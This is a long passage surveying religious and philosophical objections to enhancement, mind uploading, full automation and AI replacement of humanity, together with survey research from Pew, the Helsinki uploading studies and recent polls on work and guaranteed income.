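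The Confucian *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that we receive our bodies from our parents and must not damage them. In *A Confucian Reflection on Genetic Enhancement* (2010), the philosopher Ruiping Fan argues that children are gifts from the ancestors, and that parents should judge each kind of enhancement by whether it respects what the ancestors gave. Fan's test leaves room for some enhancement, but the replacement future looks much worse, because Mencius taught that the gravest failure towards one's parents is to leave no descendants. Sutton calls AIs our offspring, but a Confucian might ask whether they would honour their ancestors.

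Buddhists have their own reason to distrust a contented world. Their texts treat a human birth as rare good fortune, because humans suffer enough to seek liberation and have enough freedom to practise. The gods of Buddhist cosmology live such long and pleasant lives that they rarely seek liberation, and they eventually fall to lower rebirths. A digital paradise could have the same effect on its inhabitants. Buddhists need not insist on human bodies, however. In *Gentle Bridges* (1992), a book of conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama allowed that a stream of consciousness might one day have a computer as its physical basis.

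### Loyalty to the species

Secular critics cannot appeal to God's purposes, so they have to find the loss in human life itself. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nothing, including humanity, matters to the universe. People can therefore judge only from a human outlook, in which someone's being human is a perfectly good reason to help them. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans. A consistent opponent of speciesism would have to help the aliens, but Williams thought the only question left would be which side a person was on.

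If Musk had known the essay, he could have used it when Page called him a speciesist. One objection is that a racist can ask the same question. The philosopher Peter Singer pointed out that people ask it in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason. Williams had anticipated the comparison with racism. He observed that racists usually feel obliged to invent further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, while "he's a human being" needs no such support. This reply is weak on its own, because many societies have found loyalty to the tribe just as natural. A better reply appeals to family loyalty, since parents may save their own child first without thinking other children inferior or gaining any right to harm them.

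Williams's argument therefore allows humans to defend themselves, but it gives an impartial observer no reason to regret their defeat. It also applies better to a takeover than to Shiller's slow decline, which involves no enemy to side against.

### Repugnance and the limits of a good life

Many people recoil from these futures without being able to explain why. Leon Kass, a physician who later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay on human cloning, that people should take this feeling seriously. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept things that once disgusted them. But in crucial cases he considered it "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He argued that few people could fully justify their objection to incest between consenting adults, but that this does not lead them to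 accept it.

However, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes how people have used disgust to degrade Jews, women and gay men. Kass can safely claim only that repugnance gives people a reason to look for an argument. He offered one in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), arguing that mortality makes people serious about how they spend their time and makes courage possible, and that the old should make room for the young.

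Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) challenges arguments like this. Someone who thinks longer lives would be worse but shorter lives no better needs to explain why the present length is about right, or else admit to a bias towards the status quo. Kass can reply that present lifespans let each generation raise the next and then step aside. But this explains why lives should end, not why 80 years would be better than 150.

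### Designed persons

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing their children's genes to suit their own plans. He argued that adults can dispute and reject the way they were raised, but can't do the same with genes chosen for them. Someone who learned that their parents had made this choice might no longer see themselves as the sole author of their life, or as the equal of the people who designed them. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can presume that the child would consent to it.

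Critics reply that nobody chooses their own genes, and that a child with a better memory has more options. Habermas answers that a designer, unlike chance, has plans for the child, and that parents cannot know whether even a good memory will turn out to be good for the child. His argument is weakest for improvements that nearly everyone would want, and it does not apply to adults who choose implants for themselves.

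Habermas's argument seems to apply most strongly to conscious AIs, which he did not discuss, because they would be entirely designed. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds who want to uphold a particular settlement with humans. Those minds would be content because their makers had decided they should be, so for Habermas their contentment could not show that their makers had treated them as equals.

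### What would no longer continue

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the people who go on living after we die. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects that many would lose interest in cancer research, writing books and perhaps much else. He concludes that our own lives matter to us partly because strangers will carry on what we do.

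A successionist can answer that AIs would carry on what humans started. They would have no human cancers to cure, but they could finish our mathematics and play our music. Critics can reply with an argument from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), that to value something is to want that thing to last, rather than to want an equal amount of value in its place. Someone who loves an old college would not swap it for a slightly better one. Similarly, a person could admire an AI civilization and still mourn the human one.

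Bostrom and Ord would again suspect status quo bias, since our distant ancestors could have made the same objection to us. Cohen's principle gives existing things extra weight, but a large enough improvement could still justify replacing them, and Shiller thinks the improvement would be large. Critics who rely on Cohen therefore also have to argue either that the artificial lives would be less of an improvement than Shiller thinks or that humanity deserves a great deal of extra weight.

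### Which futures each view condemns

None of the secular philosophers judged all four futures, so much of the table below extends their arguments. Condemning a future is also a weaker claim than calling it an existential catastrophe. Habermas, for example, could think that gene editing wrongs children without thinking that it destroys most of the value of the future. Full automation attracts the least opposition, though Pope Francis taught in *Laudato si'* (2015) that technology should not increasingly replace human work, because work is part of the meaning of life.

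| View | Enhancement | Uploading | Full automation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic teaching | Permits within limits | Condemns | Objects to the loss of work | Condemns |
| Mormon and Christian transhumanists | Permit, often as a duty | Many could permit | Could permit | Condemn, if no humans share in the result |
| Confucian | Permits some | Doubtful, since the body is a trust | Permits if families flourish | Condemns |
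| Buddhist | Permits if it aids practice | Possible, but may feed attachment | Permits, with a warning about comfort | Depends on whether AIs can seek liberation |
| Bernard Williams | Permits | Depends on whether uploads are still "us" | Permits | Lets humans resist |
| Kass | Condemns much of it | Condemns | Wary of a life without striving | Condemns |
| Habermas | Condemns designing children, permits adults' own choices | Leaves open | Permits | Condemns designing minds to suit their makers |
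| Scheffler and Cohen | Permit gradual change | Depends on what survives | Permit if traditions continue | Count it as a grave loss |

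## Enhancement and mind uploading

Few churchgoers have read what their theologians say about brain implants, so official teaching is a poor guide to what members of a religion think. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has surveyed the public about enhancement several times. The main evidence on uploading comes from psychologists at the University of Helsinki, who ask people to read a short science fiction story and judge the man in it. Pew and the psychologists both ask whether changing or leaving the body is morally wrong, not whether a world full of implants or uploads would be a catastrophe.

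### Where Americans draw the line on enhancement

In November 2021 Pew described three technologies to 5,107 American adults:

- a computer chip in the brain that lets people process information far more quickly and accurately;
- gene editing of embryos that greatly reduces a baby's risk of serious disease;
- a robotic exoskeleton with built-in AI that makes manual workers much stronger.

Pew asked people to imagine widespread use of each enhancement and to choose between the view that this is "meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross" and the view that "we are always trying to better ourselves and this idea is no different".

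Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements such as brain implants* (2022) compares the most and least religious respondents. The highly religious (18% of the sample) attend services at least weekly, pray daily and call religion very important in their lives. The least religious (25%) seldom or never attend services or pray, and say religion matters little or not at all to them.

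| Technology | Highly religious | Least religious |
|---|---|---|
| Brain chips | 81% say they cross a line | 50% say they cross a line, 49% accept them |
| Gene editing of babies | 72% say it crosses a line, 26% accept it | 64% accept it |
| Exoskeletons | 48% say they cross a line, 50% accept them | 78% accept them |

Gene editing was the only technology on which the highly religious and the least religious had opposite majorities. Most highly religious people objected to brain chips, while the least religious split evenly. Most of the least religious had no objection to exoskeletons, while the highly religious split evenly. The gap between the groups was still large on these two technologies, at around 30 points each.

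Majorities in different religious groups also took opposite views. Among white evangelical Protestants, 72% said gene editing crosses a line, while 58% of people with no religious affiliation accepted it. Black Protestants were the only group Pew singled out in which a majority (55%) objected to exoskeletons, which 72% of the unaffiliated accepted. Disapproval of brain chips was more widespread. About 79% of white evangelicals objected to them, as did roughly two-thirds of Catholics, Black Protestants and other white Protestants, and only 46% of the unaffiliated accepted them. Atheists were the only group that leaned clearly towards accepting all three technologies.

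Believers' views can differ considerably from official teaching, as they do among Catholics. In 2008 the Vatican judged it morally wrong, given the risks at the time, to make heritable genetic changes. Yet only 51% of American Catholics said that gene editing crosses a line, a smaller share than in any of the Protestant groups.

These figures do not separate the influence of religion from that of age or politics, and highly religious Americans tend to be older and more conservative than the least religious. Pew surveyed too few Jews, Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus to report their answers. The two statements also gave respondents no way to say they were unsure. When Pew asked in 2016 whether such enhancements were morally acceptable, substantial shares said they were not sure.

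Opposition among the highly religious seems to have grown since Pew's 2016 survey of 4,726 adults. In Scientific American's *Americans Are Wary about Body-Enhancement Technologies*, Pew's Cary Funk reported that 65% of highly religious people thought brain chips crossed a line and 64% thought gene editing did. In 2021 the figures were 81% and 72%. But the least religious may have moved in the same direction. In 2016, 28% of them objected to gene editing, according to Bryan County News' *How religious commitment affects people's reactions to medical advancements*. In 2021, 64% accepted it, so as many as 36% could have objected. If that many did, the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Pew also described the technologies a little differently in the two surveys, which could account for some of the apparent rise.

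Americans agree more about what they want for themselves. In 2016, 66% of all adults said they would not want a brain chip that improved their concentration and thinking. Christianity Today reported that the figure was 79% for white evangelicals and 69% for Black Protestants, so on this question the two groups differ from the general public only in degree. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* found that a majority of adults in 2021 also called such chips a bad idea for society, which is closer to a judgment about a future with enhancement than not wanting a chip for oneself.

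In 2013 Pew asked Americans about treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to 120 or beyond. Funk notes that religious groups differed much less over these treatments than over brain chips, gene editing or synthetic blood.

### Treatment and improvement

People improve themselves all the time without anyone minding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) mentions fitness routines, eyeglasses, music lessons and meditation. Objections become much more common when a technology would take people beyond what any human can do.

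Pew's 2016 survey asked Americans about transfusions of synthetic blood that would make healthy people faster and stronger. If the transfusion would bring people up to their own peak abilities, 47% called it an appropriate use of technology. If it would take them "far above that of any human known to date", only 28% did. The technology was the same in both cases, so the 19-point drop must come from the degree of enhancement or from what respondents imagined would follow.

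Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues (2022) found a similar boundary for brain implants in *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed*. In six experiments, people read about characters with various implants and judged whether the implants were acceptable and fair. Participants approved of implants that treated a problem and were more opposed to those that boosted people beyond human levels. Opponents tended to be more easily disgusted by sexual matters and to put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, while people who knew more science fiction were more approving.

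Outside the United States, too, people's views on gene editing depend on its purpose. Pew surveyed 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020 about changing a baby's genes. The median share who thought it appropriate was 70% for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, 60% for reducing the risk of disease later in life, and 14% for making the baby more intelligent. India was an exception, with 64% in favour of editing for intelligence. Most Indians therefore approved of an enhancement that most people in a typical surveyed country rejected.

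Fairness may explain part of the pattern. Treatment helps a sick person catch up with others, whereas enhancement can put a healthy person ahead of them. Faber, Savulescu and Douglas, in *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?*, compared three possible objections to drugs that improve thinking: that the drugs are unfair, that their users don't deserve their success, and that anything the users achieve is hollow. People who thought the drugs unfair were more likely to reject them, and the other two objections explained nothing further. Similarly, 73% of Americans told Pew in 2016 that brain chips would increase inequality, because at first only the wealthy would have them.

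Objections about unfairness should be weaker in the enhancement future than they are today, because most people would have the implants. But Americans also dislike changes they cannot undo. In 2016, 51% said a brain chip would be less acceptable if its effects were permanent, and 49% said gene editing would be less acceptable if it changed the genetic makeup of the whole population. A world in which most people have edited genes comes close to the second case. Pew's questions about single technologies may therefore understate how many people would object to the future as a whole.

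The 2021 answers also suggest that people care about more than whether a technology treats illness or improves on normal abilities. Americans accepted exoskeletons most readily, even though they make the wearer much stronger than a normal human. A worker can take an exoskeleton off after a shift, and it leaves the body unchanged. Gene editing to prevent disease is much closer to medicine and has a similar purpose to vaccination, but most highly religious people rejected it, perhaps because it alters an embryo.

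### The scientist who wakes up inside a computer

No polling organisation has asked about uploading as often as Pew has asked about enhancement, so most of what researchers know about attitudes to it comes from small studies of volunteers. The Helsinki group's participants read a story, adapted from Moravec's *Mind Children*, in which a scientist injects himself with microscopic machines. The machines travel to his brain, replace his neurons one at a time, and copy the workings of his brain onto a computer. When they finish, they shut down, his body falls limp to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer.

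Participants rate the scientist's behaviour on about ten seven-point scales, including whether he acted morally and whether the law should forbid what he did. The researchers average the answers into a single score. They chose an uploading method that leaves the body lifeless so that participants wouldn't wonder about two copies of the same man.

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four such studies with 952 participants: 268 Americans recruited online, 381 visitors to a public library near Helsinki across two studies, and 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations.

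In the library studies, the researchers varied the story to find out which parts people objected to. Different visitors read that the scientist moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and they judged him about equally in every version. But only around 40 people read each version, so the researchers could have missed any difference that wasn't large. In the second library study, the scientist swallowed a capsule instead of using a needle. His heart either stopped or kept beating after his brain activity ceased, and some versions described how he felt in the computer. None of these changes made a detectable difference either. The researchers concluded that people who condemn uploading object to the transfer itself rather than to where the mind ends up.

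The readers' own attitudes were better predictors. People who value purity, agreeing for example that chastity is an important virtue, condemned the scientist more in all four studies. Among the Americans, each extra point on a seven-point purity scale went with about a quarter of a point more condemnation, even with religiosity and interest in science fiction held constant. People who liked science fiction were consistently more approving. Perhaps stories about uploading make it seem less strange, but people who already find such ideas appealing may also be more likely to read the stories.

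Sensitivity to sexual disgust also predicted condemnation of mind uploading in both studies that measured it. The questionnaire asks, for example, how disgusting it would be to hear two strangers having sex. Sensitivity to germs and dirt made no difference, which would be odd if people simply found the procedure revolting. In *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (Dolan, 2021), Michael Laakasuo, who leads the group, said his team had repeated the result many times and still could not explain it.

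These findings give only limited support to Kass's idea that repugnance reveals a deep moral truth. On average, participants rated the scientist's actions between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7 for how disgusting or dirty they were, so most were not strongly repelled. A link with disgust also does not show who is right.

The predictors also leave most of the disagreement unexplained. Among the Finnish students, purity, sexual disgust and science fiction together accounted for 9% of the variation in their judgments. The best statistical model in any of the four studies accounted for about a third.

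Fear of death had a weaker effect. Library visitors who were more anxious about dying approved slightly more of the scientist, which makes sense if they saw uploading as a way to go on living. But this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for sexual disgust.

Laakasuo and colleagues also write that people who condemn suicide were more likely to approve of uploading, and they take this as a sign that participants did not see the scientist as killing himself. That conclusion is shaky because the paper describes higher scores on its suicide scale as meaning greater acceptance of suicide. If that description is correct, people who accept suicide were more approving of uploading. The link also disappeared when the researchers took participants' other moral values into account.

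### Religion and belief in an afterlife

Religious Americans in the 2018 research condemned the scientist modestly more than other Americans did. With purity and interest in science fiction held constant, moving from the bottom of the seven-point religiosity scale to the top was associated with about two-thirds of a point more condemnation.

The results were different in Finland. Library visitors who were more religious also disapproved more, but this difference vanished when the researchers controlled for how much people valued purity and authority. They suggest that religion means something different in Finland, one of the most secular Western countries, than it does in the United States. But if churches teach people to value purity and authority, religion could still be shaping Finnish verdicts through those values. The analysis also covered only 160 people, so it could easily have missed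 a small independent effect of religion.

In a later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) asked 1,007 English speakers about a more specific belief, what happens to a person's mind after death. They then compared how three groups had judged the scientist on a scale from 1 (least approval) to 7 (most approval).

| Belief about an afterlife | People | Average approval |
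|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| There is one | 340 | 3.91 |

The differences are statistically reliable, but only differences of degree. The groups that approved most and least are two-thirds of a point apart, and all three averages are near the middle of the scale. The believers' average is so close to 4 that they may have been neutral overall. The averages alone cannot show whether most believers and most non-believers held opposing views.

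People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of the universe also approved less, whatever they believed about an afterlife. The difference was especially large among people who were uncertain about an afterlife. In that group, those who felt their lives mattered little judged the scientist much as non-believers did, and those who felt their lives mattered a great deal judged him much as believers did.

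*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* suggests that believers disapprove of uploading because they see it as an attempt to take over a decision that belongs to God, as many of them see suicide. The paper considers this more likely than the explanation that people who expect to live on after death have no need for a computer to keep them going. Lack of need does not explain moral disapproval, since most people do not need glasses and hardly anyone condemns those who wear them. Mladin's argument that uploading is a false substitute for resurrection would fit the paper's explanation. People who feel that their lives matter also tend to disapprove, possibly because they often believe that the body is sacred.

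The study did not test these explanations. The researchers had not planned the analysis before collecting the data, and it can show only a correlation between beliefs and verdicts. Participants also answered the afterlife question after reading about a man who wakes up in a computer once his body has collapsed, which might have affected some answers. The sample was unusually secular (34% atheist and 31% agnostic), so it probably included few strongly religious people, the group that objected most to brain chips in Pew's survey.

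### Approval among the manipulative

An earlier study used data from the same 1,007 people and was less flattering to supporters of uploading. Some AI safety researchers fear that the first person to upload could be callous and would then use superhuman abilities to dominate everyone else. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether callous people are especially likely to approve of the technology.

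They registered a prediction in advance that people with psychopathic traits, such as impulsiveness and a lack of remorse, would approve more. The link was weak and disappeared when they adjusted their statistical model. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, a calculating tendency to manipulate others for one's own benefit, which predicted approval more reliably. The researchers suggest that impulsive people have little use for a technology that brings power only in the long run, while patient, manipulative people might find it attractive.

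The paper calls the association strong, but the simple correlation between Machiavellianism and approval was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval. Manipulativeness is therefore a weak predictor of support for uploading, and many supporters are not manipulative. The researchers also found the link only after their original prediction had failed. Approving of a scientist who uploads himself is also different from wanting to do the same or planning to take over the world afterwards. The result gives AI safety researchers a reason to study the question further, but it is weak evidence about who would use the technology.

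Utilitarian leanings predicted approval somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.26. The researchers measured these leanings with 12 dilemmas in which a person can save several people by harming one, for example by pushing a bystander off a footbridge. But callous people also tend to find such sacrifices acceptable, even if they aren't utilitarians in the philosophical sense, so the dilemmas may partly measure how little a person minds hurting someone.

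People more prone to sexual disgust disapproved more, and this was the largest correlation with people's judgments, at −0.32. Political conservatives also disapproved more, but sexual disgust still predicted disapproval after the researchers controlled for politics.

### Who would choose to upload

A reader can respect the choice the scientist in the story makes for himself without wanting to copy it. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked 128 people whether they would upload if their own body were dying. The participants first spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads. Nathan, from the television comedy *Upload*, lives in a luxurious virtual resort. Simon, from the video game *Soma*, wakes up in a ruined underwater station long after his brain was scanned.

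After seeing these stories, 38% of participants said they would upload. In a 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said they would, and almost twice as many said they would not. The researchers conclude that the public has become more favourable, but with samples this small the difference could be due to chance. Participants in the later study had also just spent more than an hour with two sympathetic characters who had survived as uploads, and the study had no comparison group that answered without seeing them.

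When participants ranked the benefits of uploading, being there for loved ones after death came first by a wide margin, followed by greater happiness and freedom from physical pain. Enhancing one's mental abilities, which transhumanists value highly, ranked much lower. Participants most feared mental abuse or torture, presumably because whoever controls the computer also controls the person in it. Next came the fear that life would lose its meaning, followed by hacking and being just a copy. Conflict with religious or spiritual beliefs ranked slightly below these.

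Many participants did not want to live in a virtual world. Just over half preferred to have a physical body after being uploaded, and living as an avatar was the least popular option. Participants were not keen on robot bodies either. These preferences count against the uploading future as described, in which most people live as software. Some people who would accept uploading in principle might still want a physical body.

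Not everyone wanted to live forever. Offered a choice, 41% of participants preferred a fixed life extension whose length they could decide, and over a third preferred immortality. Those who chose the extension worried that endless life would become lonely or boring, or that they would be unable to end it. Just under a quarter wanted neither. Some of them said that God had planned how long they should live, and one participant had made peace with death, finding "a charm in becoming compost".

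Most participants said they would be troubled by no longer being strictly human. Most also said that life as an upload would be worth living, usually because they saw it as a new chapter, so at least some participants held both views.

### Whether the person survives

The Helsinki story avoids the question of whether an upload is the same person by stating that the scientist wakes up inside the computer. A reader who takes this at face value has no reason to think he died. Most of Thornton's participants, however, were concerned that an upload would not truly be them, and only a minority saw life as an upload as a direct continuation of their previous self. Still, 28% said they would be willing to survive as a copy.

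Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Some think a person continues only as long as their living brain or body does, so an upload could at best be a very good likeness. Others think survival depends on memories, character and other mental connections, so a person could survive in a computer that preserved these connections. On one version of this second view, a person whose mind was copied without destroying the brain would continue as both the original and the upload, and the two would then become less alike as they had different experiences.

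In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One question, listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, asked whether uploading ("brain replaced by digital emulation") would be survival or death. About 54% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards death, and about 28% accepted or leaned towards survival. The rest gave other answers, such as that the question was too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter.

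This does not seem to come from a general dislike of changing human nature. In the same survey, about 64% of philosophers thought human genetic engineering was permissible, and about 19% thought it was not. Slightly more said they would choose immortality than said they would not. Many philosophers who accept enhancement evidently think that uploading would not keep anyone alive.

If uploading is death, most people in the uploading future have died and left behind software that remembers being them, much as AIs outlive humanity in the replacement future. A total utilitarian could still call this a success if the uploads lived well. But people who uploaded to stay with their families would not have got what they wanted, and their families might never find out, because they would still be talking to the uploads every day.

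## A world in which people no longer need to work

Full automation would leave people's bodies and minds as they are, but nobody would have to earn a living and no employer would need workers. People who see work as a burden they bear for money should welcome that future, while those who think people need work for other reasons may see it as a loss.

### Toil, or something people need

Economists have traditionally treated work as a burden that people accept in exchange for pay, and Adam Smith called it "toil and trouble". The anthropologist David Graeber argued that many jobs are tedious or pointless. If AI did those jobs and everyone shared the proceeds, people would keep the income and could spend their days with their children or on whatever interested them.

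The opposing case is that a job gives people colleagues, a routine, a place in society and a sense of being useful, none of which a monthly payment replaces. It also gives them bargaining power, because employers and governments have good reason to look after people whose labour they depend on. People who live on payments have no labour to withhold, so they can't strike. Someone who hates their job and finds no meaning in it can still worry about losing this power.

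Catholic teaching supports the second view. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) calls on people to protect the dignity of work and rejects the idea that a full life consists of "having more". But Catholic Stand's commentary, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, criticises the chapter on work for relying on "the categories of 1891 and 1981", the years of two earlier encyclicals on labour. Those categories, which include fair pay, unemployment and the dignity of the worker, help Catholics judge how an employer treats workers but are less useful for judging a society that needs no workers.

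### Expecting job losses

In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 American adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. People aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect losses, at 63%.

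These answers are forecasts. Pew Research Center (2026) asked what people "think" AI will lead to, so someone who wants a life of leisure and someone who fears redundancy could both answer "fewer jobs". The question also didn't specify how people without jobs would live. In December 2025, Rasmussen Reports also asked for a forecast, but of something closer to full automation, and 64% of American adults thought AI would probably do most jobs within 25 years.

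People can expect AI to automate their jobs without wanting it to. In a worldwide survey by two nonprofits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust, 40% of respondents expected AI to automate their job within ten years, but only 21% thought it should (Perrigo, 2026, *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*).

### Guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income

The two nonprofits also asked people what kind of society they want. In Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 1,041 people in 64 countries chose between two futures in which AI handles most tasks. In the "Guaranteed Jobs Society", everyone has work, with shorter hours and better conditions. In the "Guaranteed Income Society", everyone has an income and work is no longer central to life. Of the respondents, 52% chose the jobs society and 39% chose the income society.

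Guaranteed jobs were more popular than guaranteed income in every region with a substantial sample, though only narrowly in North America (47% to 41%). People who were struggling financially also preferred jobs, but those who disliked their current job were about evenly split. Supporters of guaranteed jobs often mentioned purpose, identity and the company of others. Supporters of guaranteed income also valued purpose, but thought people could find it "without having to work just to survive".

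Participants also voted on one another's reasons, and religious and national groups differed sharply. Only 10% of Buddhists agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness, corruption and decadence, compared with 75% of participants in Indonesia. But this was only one reason for preferring jobs, and the Collective Intelligence Project found much less disagreement over the preference itself. The Buddhist and Indonesian groups must have been small, since about a thousand participants were spread over 64 countries. The organisers recruited people online, two-thirds of them under 35, and do not present the results as a representative poll.

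Distrust may partly explain the preference for jobs. In the same survey, 56% of participants did not trust their government to do what is right. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, told Perrigo that people are more confident that they can get ahead through work than that the AI economy will provide them with a good and stable income. People who reason this way object to a future in which the payments might stop, and they might welcome full automation if they were sure the payments would continue.

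In the largest survey on the subject, the American polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that respondents broadly agreed that jobs provide dignity and purpose. Younger people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of them did. Consistent Democrats leaned more towards a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred a government job guarantee.

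In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans how the government should protect people from job losses caused by AI. Its report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), gives the answers by how people vote.

| What the government should do | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create good-paying jobs | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Give people money directly | 21% | 15% | 13% |
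| Not intervene | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| Not sure | 13% | 15% | 15% |

All three groups put jobs far ahead of income, and they differed more over whether the government should act at all. However, the question's wording favoured jobs, because it compared "good-paying" jobs with only enough money to "meet their basic needs". *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of leading with its most alarming results and of testing a political advertisement that made a baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. That criticism is more about how the firm presented its findings than about these answers.

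A guaranteed income is more popular when people aren't offered jobs as an alternative. In 2017 Pew Research Center asked Americans about a world where machines compete with human workers on a large scale. Fortune (2017) reported that 61% favoured a guaranteed income to cover basic needs, but 85% favoured restricting robots to dangerous or unhealthy work. Many Americans seem willing to accept a guaranteed income if machines take their jobs, but would rather keep the jobs.

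### The price of quitting

People seem more willing to stop working when asked about their own job. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked 7,106 workers in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India how much guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. The offers started at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120%, with benefits such as healthcare and pensions preserved. A slight majority would quit for 80% of their salary and about three-quarters would quit for all of it, while one-fifth would not quit even for 120%.

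Jacobs models the smallest payment a worker would accept, *T*, as follows:

*T = M + (W − L) / α*

Here *M* is the worker's pay, *W* is everything else they get from working, *L* is what they would get from life without the job, and *α* is how much they value each extra unit of money. If work gives someone more purpose and company than they could find elsewhere, *W* is larger than *L* and they will demand more than their salary to leave. The median worker accepted 80% of their salary, so according to the model they would give up a fifth of their pay to leave the job, even after counting the purpose and company it provides.

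Jacobs stresses how much people would lose without work, and the fifth of workers who refused every offer support his view. But most workers' answers fit the view of work as toil better than the surveys about society do. People may think that others need jobs more than they do, or they may want to leave a particular job without wanting jobs to disappear.

Class made little difference, with 21% of low earners and 22% of high earners refusing every offer. White-collar workers were slightly more likely to refuse every offer than blue-collar workers (21% versus 17%). Motives mattered more, since 23% of those who worked mainly for purpose and learning refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who worked mainly for pay. Older workers also required slightly more money than younger ones to accept.

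About 29% of the Indian workers surveyed refused every offer, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries. But 77% of the Indian sample had degrees, because Jacobs could reach only people who were online, so the sample does not represent Indian workers in general.

Leaving one job is also different from living in a world without jobs. Workers motivated by status accepted the lowest offers, and 55% of them said they would use a guaranteed income to look for other work or start a business. Under full automation, nobody would need to hire them, and any business they started would have to compete with AI. Those who work mainly for pay would lose less, since 79% of them would choose leisure or travel.

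### People who already live without work

Some groups already live without work, so the evidence isn't limited to surveys of what people imagine it would be like. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on several of these groups. Losing a job usually damages mental health and life satisfaction, beyond the effect of the lost income. Retirees generally report high wellbeing if they chose to retire, although they risk cognitive decline and may lose some sense of purpose.

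When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even if their income and daily routine stay the same. They are still not working, but nobody expects them to any more. Some of the harm of unemployment therefore comes from social expectations, which might fade in a society where nobody had a job. Chan and colleagues think those expectations will persist at first, especially if AI displaces some workers but not others.

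Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins, which seems to contradict what the workers in Jacobs's survey said they would do. But lottery winners who stay in their jobs keep both the winnings and the salary, while Jacobs asked people to choose between the salary and a guaranteed income. People may also be more likely to say they would quit than to actually quit.

Chan and colleagues also looked at people whose partners support them financially. Those who prefer this arrangement can do well, but dependence can make it harder to leave an unhappy relationship, and they are vulnerable if the support ends. In the full automation future, everyone would depend in a similar way on whoever controlled the machines, so even a contented population would have reason to share the worry about bargaining power.

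### Which jobs people would give to machines

People may object to automating a job because they think AI would do it badly, or because they think a machine should not do it however well it performs. Better AI would remove only the first kind of objection. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how much opposition would remain.

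Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports a survey of 2,357 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant rated a sample from a list of 940 occupations, judging first whether AI should do the job with its current abilities, and then whether it should if it could do the job better than humans and at lower cost. The researchers also used a seven-point scale to measure "moral repugnance", the sense that using AI for a job is inherently wrong whatever the benefits.

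The public supported automating 30% of occupations with AI as it was at the time, and 58% with better and cheaper AI. People still opposed automating about 12% because they found the idea morally repugnant. They were reluctant to automate the rest but did not find the idea repugnant. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) lists nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers among these contested jobs. Nearly everyone was happy for AI to assist human workers.

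*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, lists the occupations with the highest and lowest repugnance scores.

| Highest scores | | Lowest scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
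| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

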